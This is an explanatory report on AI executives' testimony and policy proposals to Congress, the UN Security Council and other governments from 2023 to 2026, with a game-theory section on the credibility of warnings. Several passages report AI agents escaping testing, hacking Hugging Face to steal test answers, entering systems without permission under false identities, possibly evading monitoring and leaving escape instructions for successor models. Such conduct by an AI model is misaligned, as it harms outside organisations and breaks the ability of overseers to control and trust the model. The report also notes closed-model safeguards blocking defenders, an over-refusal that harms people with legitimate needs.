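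In December 2025, Anthropic testified to Congress about cyberattacks that had already happened. The company had disclosed in November that hackers working for the Chinese state had attacked about thirty organisations, using its model Claude to do most of the hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee invited Amodei to explain. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, testified in his place on 17 December. He asked for government testing for national security risks and for advanced chips to be kept away from China, requests similar to Clark's in June and Chhabra's to the Senate two weeks earlier.

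Amodei grew more impatient with Congress in 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. That month Anthropic also began promoting a framework for regulating advanced AI to federal and state lawmakers.

### The September essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

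Amodei's second reason was the July incident at OpenAI. He argued that the agents did little damage only because they weren't capable enough to do more. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

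He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
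3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

The first step would give outsiders a way to check the other two. Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights. An evaluator working inside the company can look for what Anthropic left out.

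Amodei also said democracies could slow down only so far on their own. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes." He had told the Senate much the same in 2023.

The essay was less consistent with Amodei's 2023 statements on timing. He wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense back then," because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet he had told senators in 2023 that strict standards might cause a substantial slowdown and that this might be necessary. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about pausing for its own sake and the second is about a delay caused by testing. But the bacteria comparison applies only to research on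 the models themselves. Setting up a testing agency and training its staff takes years, and Congress could have used extra time for that in 2023 regardless of what the models could do.

### The weekend of 12 and 13 September

The heads of the rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the Saturday. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, wrote that "Dario is right," although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and names one prominent dissenter, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

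The day before, Altman had already told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

The endorsements were short and made few commitments. Altman agreed with Amodei that companies should pace frontier development, but in that post he didn't say what the pace should be, who would decide, or whether he now accepted the mandatory approvals he had argued against in June. Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether the leaders all agreed on what "slow" and outside oversight meant.

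AI company leaders were also under pressure. With the midterm elections 51 days away, some legislators were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

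David Sacks, a technology investor who had worked in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. His test of sincerity is good but incomplete, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, which is the usual reason for wanting a law. Congress was in no position to pass one quickly. Gold and Wu found no consensus there on the Monday, and Parekh writes that Washington later called the episode a hoax.

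### Amodei's five demands

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, and Parekh's summary sets out what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the dangers each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
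2. **Testing and auditing.** The government, or third parties that it licenses, would test the models and could block both their release and further training inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the inside access that Anthropic had accepted voluntarily. The model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
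5. **Pacing.** Once models reached set levels of capability, a company couldn't train or deploy a stronger one unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The main change since 2023 is that these rules begin long before a model's release. Amodei's Senate testimony had already mentioned tests during training, but he and Altman both focused on what a model might do after release. A law that applied only to products on sale would not cover the July incident, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, or a company's use of an unreleased model to speed up its research.

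The second demand is licensing in all but name, and it brings Amodei close to Altman's position of May 2023.

The speed limit is the newest idea, and Parekh thinks Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose it. When a company finishes training a model, its researchers can immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the new model makes that work faster, the next one arrives sooner and speeds up the one after that. Amodei recommended a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model this way, which would allow at most four to six such rounds a year. Companies could continue their research with older models during the wait.

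Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for itself, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year and so do little to restrain a fast cycle. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei answered that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that the period might grow. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying this delay is "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

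Amodei attached conditions that his own industry might dislike. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that companies that comply with the law should still be open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. Hawley had pressed for lawsuits in 2023 as an alternative to an agency, while Amodei wanted both lawsuits and an agency.

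Anthropic had been privately pitching a milder bill to lawmakers. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would also have preempted some state laws.

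A regulator would struggle to show that a disaster is imminent before anyone has used the model, so this veto would probably be rare. The fifth demand in the November essay would make a company stop if its safety work has fallen behind, even if nobody can point to a particular attack. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had been promoting since June, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* quotes the company's description of the policies as "sensible." Anthropic's position may have hardened between October and the end of November, or the draft may be what the company thought Congress would pass and the essay what Amodei would prefer. The Democrats' election victory came between the draft and the essay and made a stronger bill more realistic.

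The essay won few people over at first, and Terry described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stricter regulation than Amodei does, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but thought Anthropic's safety standards were "still woefully inadequate." He also objected to the company's strategy of leading by example from the front of the field, because racing to stay ahead makes rivals race too.

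### Attempts to make them testify

In 2023, Congress invited the chief executives to friendly hearings. After the agents escaped in July 2026, some legislators wanted the executives to explain the failure under oath.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters on 10 August. The first asked Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies and complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond to the threats posed by AI development." The signers wanted testimony on what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. Rozen (2026) reports in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that 29 members signed the second letter, to OpenAI, and 22 signed the third, to Anthropic. They asked OpenAI how it monitored agents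 during tests and whether the agents had evaded its controls, citing a report that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests. They also asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They wanted answers by 24 August.

Casar couldn't force anyone to answer. In the House, the majority party chairs every committee, and the chairs decide which hearings to hold. A subpoena requires either the chair's approval or a majority vote of the committee. The minority can call its own witnesses only once the majority has scheduled a hearing on the subject. The decision was therefore up to Johnson and the Republican chairs. Johnson had already heard from Altman in private in June.

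Both companies replied. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published on 2 September, Representative Casar acknowledges that they supplied some information but complains that neither was as transparent as the letters had demanded. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on new models in place until independent oversight existed. They asked for voluntary restraint because, as the minority, they couldn't pass a law requiring it.

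The Australian Senate inquiry that had asked both men to appear had a similar problem, because it had no practical way to compel an executive who lives in California. The Greens, a minor party, ran the inquiry. Stan reports that a second committee, led by the governing Labor Party, had not invited either man. The inquiry's next hearing was due in Canberra on 1 October. Its chair, Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, argued that "this can't all be done behind closed doors." Both companies had a reason to cooperate, though, because they were asking the Australian government to let them train models on more Australian content.

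Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue, with a separate heading for AI companies. As of early December 2026, no committee appears to have announced a date for Altman or Amodei to testify.

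### Why the message changed

The new administration best explains why the companies' requests changed in 2025. Donald Trump returned to office that January and quickly revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and Republicans had taken over the Senate. Within four months, Altman had dropped his call for licensing. Anthropic, which had once asked for tests that a model must pass, asked for transparency instead. Two rival companies softened their requests in the same few months, which suggests that both were responding to what the new government would accept.

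New evidence about the danger can't explain that shift, because the models were becoming more capable of harm. Evidence about China might explain it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, so a delay for approvals could have looked riskier than before. Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry and let China get ahead, but he asked for the agency anyway. By 2025 he was giving that worry more weight. OpenAI also had more to lose by then, since it was spending heavily on data centres and needed new products to pay for them.

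The change of government doesn't explain the shift in message during 2026. Trump was president both in June, when Altman argued against approvals, and in September, when Altman endorsed a slower pace. In August, Trump was still warning that too much regulation could hamper American companies competing with China.

New evidence explains the change better. OpenAI's own agents hacked another company between Altman's two statements. Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development also got some outside support in November, when the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei's other explanation, that exponential progress was a warning sign, is weaker. He gave it to CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, but he had described exponential growth to the Senate in 2023 and drawn a different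 conclusion. By 2026, however, AI had begun driving some of the growth.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, emphasises commercial interest. When Amodei proposed the slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that a company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down, but allows that Amodei's concern might be genuine. This motive doesn't explain why Amodei wanted mandatory tests in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company well behind OpenAI. It also doesn't easily explain why the companies behind Anthropic endorsed the plan, unless they thought a post on social media would have no consequences for them.

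Fear of harsher laws could explain why they all agreed on the same day, since Sanders's proposals threatened all of them. The effect of that fear is hard to separate from the effect of new evidence, because the same incidents alarmed both the executives and the legislators. Private lobbying is more revealing, because a company has less to gain from looking responsible in private. The only private proposal to have leaked, Anthropic's draft bill, would have let the government block far fewer models than Amodei proposed in a public essay six weeks later.

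## What have they told the UN Security Council and other governments?

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and Jack Clark of Anthropic was the only company representative to brief it. Clark said governments could not leave AI to companies like his own. Three years later, Altman and Amodei told the Council that people could lose control of AI altogether. The warnings had become much starker, but both times the companies asked less of the Council than of Congress.

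### Clark's speech in 2023

Clark argued that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors." He recalled that about ten years earlier, the British company DeepMind had taught an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong. By 2023, he said, systems using the same techniques could beat human pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and lay out computer chips. Clark expected companies to keep shaping the technology because they had the computers, the data and the money.

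Clark asked the ambassadors to think of AI as a kind of human labour that becomes cheaper and more capable over time. A company that can sell a substitute for workers will gain political influence. In a note published with the speech, he named safety and this concentration of power as the two central issues in AI. He wrote that even if someone fully solved safety, society might become so unstable that the solution would matter little.

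Clark also described two dangers in the technology itself:

- **Misuse.** A system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone build a biological weapon.
- **Unpredictability.** Clark compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. Users find abilities that the developer never anticipated, and a system may behave in harmful ways after release that nobody noticed in the laboratory.

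He gave no date or probability for either danger. A week later, Amodei gave the Senate a date for the biological danger, so Anthropic had a forecast it could have shared with the Council.

Clark mainly asked for better tests. He said AI should be rigorously evaluated, as people are when they apply to join the emergency services or the army. The EU, China, the United States and Britain were all planning policies that relied on testing in some form, but nobody had agreed how to test a frontier model for misuse or safety. He wanted governments to invest in developing those tests, and warned that "grand policy ideas" without good measurement would fail.

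This modest request didn't fit his main complaint very well. A good test shows a government what a model can do, but it doesn't change who owns the model or stop a handful of companies from gaining the political influence that worried Clark. He also didn't ask for any power to block a model that failed, although Amodei asked the Senate for that the following week. The most likely reason he asked for so little is that the Security Council deals with states and has no means of supervising a company in San Francisco.

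### Zeng's briefing and the first replies

According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said current AI systems only process information and have no real understanding, so nobody should trust them as responsible agents that help people make decisions. He worried that people would rely on systems that were less intelligent than they seemed, while Clark was mainly afraid of capable systems that people might misuse or fail to predict.

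Professor Zeng also told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction, both soon and in the long term, because people have found no protection against systems that exploit human weaknesses. Clark, the company co-founder, never mentioned extinction, although critics often suspect AI companies of raising it to make their products sound powerful.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the companies' warnings as evidence in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), saying that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of potentially catastrophic and existential risks. He welcomed calls for a new UN body and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. OpenAI's leaders had suggested a similar agency for superintelligence two months earlier. Guterres also said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because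 the public could already use powerful models, software moved around the world almost without trace, and private companies were in the lead.

The governments mostly raised other issues. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse," while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should host the discussion and preferred to leave it to specialised forums. Clark had mentioned AI fighter pilots only as an example of progress, but many members wanted humans to keep control of autonomous weapons, and Ecuador called these weapons an existential challenge that the Council was ignoring.

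The states therefore responded little, at least directly, to Clark's warning about private power. The United Arab Emirates came closest to his urgency, saying that there was a brief period in which the important parties were willing to agree on rules. But it wanted those rules to stop AI from spreading hatred and misinformation, which wasn't Clark's subject.

The United States was still willing to use the Council to discuss AI at that point, and convened the second formal meeting on the subject in December 2024, according to Security Council Report. The academics Bengio and Choi briefed the Council in 2025. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-generated transcript, Bengio lists concentrated power, malicious use and loss of human control as the main risks. The Council therefore heard about all three from someone with no frontier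 model to sell a year before the company leaders raised them.

### Why France invited Altman and Amodei

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that France called the meeting of 23 September 2026 because the companies' own models had caused security incidents. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to their test. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

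He wrote that he had summoned the executives, but the Council can only invite outside briefers, so Altman and Amodei chose to come. They came partly as experts and partly to answer for their models' actions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude reached other organisations' systems during tests.

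In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), Altman says, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He was worried about misuse, including for biological weapons, and about AI advancing faster than its developers could control it. Altman was more specific than in May 2023, when he told senators only that things could go "quite wrong." Amodei's view had hardly changed, since he had testified in 2023 that AI could, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

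Both men also promoted their companies. Amodei announced that Anthropic had discovered a molecular machine that might be a new way of editing genes. Right after his warning about humanity, he said Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks. That may be true, but it was an odd claim to make at a meeting held partly because of Claude's break-ins.

### The promises to slow down

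Altman and Amodei promised the Council that they would slow down if safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei saying Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each new release was safe. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Both companies had released new models in the week or so before the meeting.

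Neither promise included a test that outsiders could apply. Each company would decide for itself when a threat was serious enough and how long to wait. A government couldn't tell whether a company that kept going had found no reason to slow down or had found one and ignored it.

Altman told the Council that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, a concession that undercuts the usual argument that a company can't slow down alone. Bengio, who spoke first, had just made the same point as an accusation, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they wanted to.

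If both of them were right, Altman and Amodei needed a different argument for regulation. Amodei offered one when he said that, whatever Anthropic did, the risks were bigger than any one company. A careful developer that holds back its own models can't make a careless one do the same.

### What they asked the Council for

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of the proposals. Altman asked for:

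- common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are
- fast, accurate systems for reporting AI incidents and classifying them
- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly discovered threats

He also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, because a company would need the evidence before the system existed. But he doesn't appear to have said who would judge whether a company had met it. His three listed proposals would all give governments more information without letting them stop anything, which is consistent with his position in Washington in June, when he supported testing without approvals.

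Amodei proposed three kinds of international cooperation. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was a way for states to evaluate frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. The third was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

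The weapons ban would be the easiest to agree on and would probably add the least, because most countries have already joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons by any means. The treaty has no inspection system, so Amodei's second proposal was more valuable and much harder to carry out. Bengio had warned the Council in 2025 that rival countries would need new verification technology, in software and hardware, before they could trust each other's promises about AI.

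Bengio asked for more than either executive. He wanted licensing for frontier AI, as Altman once had. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He runs a nonprofit that researches safe-by-design AI, so his proposals would also help his own work, though he has much less money at stake than Altman or Amodei.

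He also told the ambassadors that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. He answered that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. Independent confirmation is a better reason to believe the warnings than anything Altman or Amodei could say about their sincerity.

### Delangue's different position

Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, was the least alarmed of the four. He told the Council that the biggest risk was "asymmetry of powerful AI," meaning that attackers, a few companies or a few countries would have it while everyone else did not. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and said describing it in human terms or with science-fiction imagery leads to bad decisions. Barrot had earlier compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

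*Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Delangue's best evidence, which came from Hugging Face's response to the attack. When the company's staff tried to use closed frontier models to respond, the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used an Nvidia version of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Delangue concluded that the world needed more open AI to defend itself.

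The story is a real problem for closed developers, because a safeguard that blocks discussion of an attack also blocks the victim, at least until the developer can verify who is asking. The story is weaker evidence that open models are safer overall, because attackers can also download an open model that is good enough to defend a network, and they can strip out any safeguards. Delangue also has a business interest in open models.

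Delangue's proposal on disclosure would have hurt the closed companies most. He wanted to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. Under Altman's incident reports, a company would describe what happened in its own words. Outsiders could check that description against a full trace. Delangue said similar incidents had taken place inside frontier companies months before Hugging Face disclosed its own. A company might reasonably object that a raw trace could teach others how to repeat the attack or expose a victim's data.

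### How governments responded in 2026

Trump had turned down the main idea the day before, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said he would not stifle it. He also said America was leading China "by a lot." The United States can veto any Council resolution, so the Council could not impose binding rules unless the US government changed its position.

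Kratsios repeated the position at the meeting, adding that the United States wanted its allies to share in AI's benefits. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." This position allowed for talks, as long as they didn't lead to an institution with authority over American companies.

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) summarises several other replies. Barrot said AI should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and he wanted a global system of rules within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on controls for itself, so Russia and the United States both opposed global control. The deputy ambassador also said any dialogue should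 be between governments, which left little place for company executives.

Britain was the most receptive. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. He treated the executives' request for outside control of the technology they were building as a reason to believe them.

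The most realistic request was probably for incident notifications. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary said Washington and Beijing were discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and the two countries reached a narrow deal on incidents around the time of the meeting. Altman and Amodei were in effect asking for a wider version of what their own government already wanted.

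The companies' warnings were by then only a small part of the debate at the UN. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Guterres also became more demanding of the companies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council in November that governments should hold AI developers to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines.

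### Meetings behind closed doors

Accounts of what the same executives tell governments in private vary in reliability. They come from official statements, participants who speak to reporters, and unnamed people.

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. The official account lists the topics as being more open with policymakers and the public, checking that AI systems are safe, and protecting them from malicious actors. Altman told reporters afterwards that the participants were surprisingly close to agreement. The official account doesn't attribute any argument to a particular executive, so it doesn't show whether Altman had already suggested the licensing agency that he backed in the Senate twelve days later.

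Schumer said that at the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, he asked everyone present whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. The show of hands is confirmed but gives very little information, because supporters of strict licensing and supporters of voluntary labels could both have raised their hands. Hawley refused to attend, objecting that Congress was taking private advice from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

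According to unnamed people in the room who spoke to the *Washington Post*, the technology critic Tristan Harris said his team had spent about $800 to strip the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and had then got it to explain how to make a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find the information online. The same dispute had arisen in July over Amodei's biosecurity study. At a public hearing, an expert could have explained what the model added to an ordinary search.

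In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended a lunch at the G7 summit in France. In September, Amodei had dinner with Trump. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted that Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei was calling for. In November, Amodei published an essay asking for stricter rules than the one he had published before the dinner.

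### What privacy buys and costs

Anthropic's briefings to officials about its Mythos models are probably the best example of evidence that should be shared privately. These models are very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and a convincing demonstration might include a working attack on a system that hasn't been patched yet.

Executives may also be more candid in private. A chief executive who publicly admits that a safeguard failed could face lawsuits or a falling share price, and might tell a regulator much more if the admission stays confidential. This helps only if officials can use what they learn. If they have no power to delay a release, they may learn of a problem and be able to do little except keep it secret.

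The main drawback of private briefings is that claims can go unchallenged, as Anthropic's briefings on its 2023 biology study show. An outside critic might have pointed out that nobody had run a large enough comparison with an internet search. Amodei then told senators who had not seen the evidence how the people briefed had reacted. The forum shows that a private meeting can include critics, but only if the organiser invites them.

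The lack of a record also makes it easy to tell different audiences different things. The few private requests that have become public can at least be set beside the public ones:

| Date | Setting | Speaker | Could a government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing | Altman | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| July 2023 | UN Security Council | Clark | Not proposed |
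| July 2023 | Senate hearing | Amodei | Yes, if it failed safety tests |
| September 2026 | UN Security Council | Altman and Amodei | Not among their reported proposals |
| October 2026 (date of leak) | Confidential draft bill | Anthropic | Yes, but only if large-scale harm was imminent |
| November 2026 | Published essay | Amodei | Yes, including during training |

The gap between Anthropic's leaked draft and Amodei's November essay fits the suspicion that companies are bold in public and cautious in private. But Amodei's public requests at the UN sessions were weaker than the private draft, because they didn't include any veto. The differences seem to depend at least as much on what each audience could do. Congress can give an agency power over an American company, while the Security Council would need the agreement of five permanent members that disagree about whether global rules should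 exist.

The comparison is harder to make for OpenAI. Johnson's account of his private meeting with Altman in June 2026 roughly matches what Altman was asking for in public at the time, but Johnson had his own reasons to prefer light rules. One leaked bill and one politician's summary are too little evidence to show that either company says something different in private. Leaks are also a biased sample, because people tend to leak what will embarrass someone.

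## When is a warning from a builder worth believing?

A legislator who can't test a frontier model has to judge a builder's warning partly by the builder's motives. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. Their work suggests that a builder with something to gain can still tell Congress something useful, though usually less than a neutral expert could. It also suggests that a builder's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than its statements. By that standard, Anthropic has backed its warnings better than OpenAI has, mostly since September 2026.

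### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Most forecasts about AI are close to cheap talk because it is hard to prove that a forecaster lied.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed speaker's message can convey to a listener whose decision affects them both. Wolitzky (2024) gives the standard example in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides for MIT students. To apply it here, let the danger from AI be a number θ between 0 and 1. The speaker knows θ, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The listener chooses how strictly to regulate, a, on the same scale and wants a to match θ, so the listener's loss is (a − θ)². The speaker wants regulation to be stricter than the listener does by a fixed amount b, the speaker's bias, so the speaker's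 loss is (a − θ − b)². The listener knows b.

The speaker can't credibly report exact numbers in this setting. Suppose b is 0.1 and the listener takes every number at face value. A speaker who knows that the danger is 0.5 will say 0.6. Once the listener starts subtracting 0.1 to correct for this, the speaker will say 0.7, and soon the listener can learn nothing from the numbers.

A rougher message can still work. Suppose the speaker reports only whether the danger is below or above a cutoff c. A listener who hears "below" regulates at the middle of the lower range, c/2, and one who hears "above" regulates at (1 + c)/2. The speaker will be honest only if a danger of exactly c makes the two outcomes equally attractive, which means that the speaker's ideal, c + b, lies halfway between them:

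c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

When the bias b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The message "below 0.3" leads to regulation of 0.15, and "above 0.3" leads to 0.65. A speaker at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. A third category would require a bias below 1/12, so the speaker can credibly convey only this one split. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and no message is informative.

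One split still cuts the listener's expected squared error by 63%. But warnings can fail to inform even when the speaker's bias is small. If the listener ignores every warning, the speaker has no reason to word one carefully, and then the listener is right to ignore them all. Officials who have decided that AI warnings are a hoax may be in this position.

In this model, precision alone doesn't make a warning more credible. Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast for biological weapons sounded better informed than Altman's remark that things could go "quite wrong," but senators had reason to give the figure extra weight only if they could check the evidence for it.

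A builder's ranking of dangers can be more credible than its claims about how large they are. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a customer to buy either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the customer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a builder who wants Congress to worry about AI in general has little reason to lie about which danger is worst. Amodei gave senators such a ranking in 2023, when he told them to concentrate on large-scale misuse. But the argument requires that the seller not care which good the customer buys, and an AI company would probably rather have Congress think about bioweapons than about copyright.

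### Advice against the adviser's bias

The precision of an alarming message also depends on the direction of the speaker's bias. In the example, the speaker leans towards alarm, so "above 0.3" leaves a wide range of possible dangers. If the speaker instead wants rules 0.1 weaker than the danger warrants, the cutoff moves to 0.7 and the alarming message becomes the more precise of the two.

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that it can be rational to seek out biased advice. Myers (1998) applied Calvert's model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. The main reason, according to Myers, is that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral adviser can't provide. For example, if a known hawk opposes a war, the war is probably a bad idea.

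Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a formal model that shows the size of the effect. Suppose a new policy is worth anything from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. An adviser who dislikes the policy by 0.5 endorses it only if it is worth more than 0.5, so the endorsement implies an average value of 0.75. An adviser who likes it by 0.5 endorses it if it is worth more than −0.5, so the endorsement implies an average of only 0.25. The effect has a limit, because an adviser who would oppose the policy whatever its value tells the listener nothing.

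Letterie and Swank then add a parliament that has to approve the policy. A leader who only wants to learn should choose an adviser with similar views, but one who also has to persuade a sceptical parliament should choose an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's. This may partly explain why senators who wanted an AI agency were glad to have Altman as a witness. A company chief who asks for rules on his own company might sway their colleagues who distrust regulation and would ignore a campaigner.

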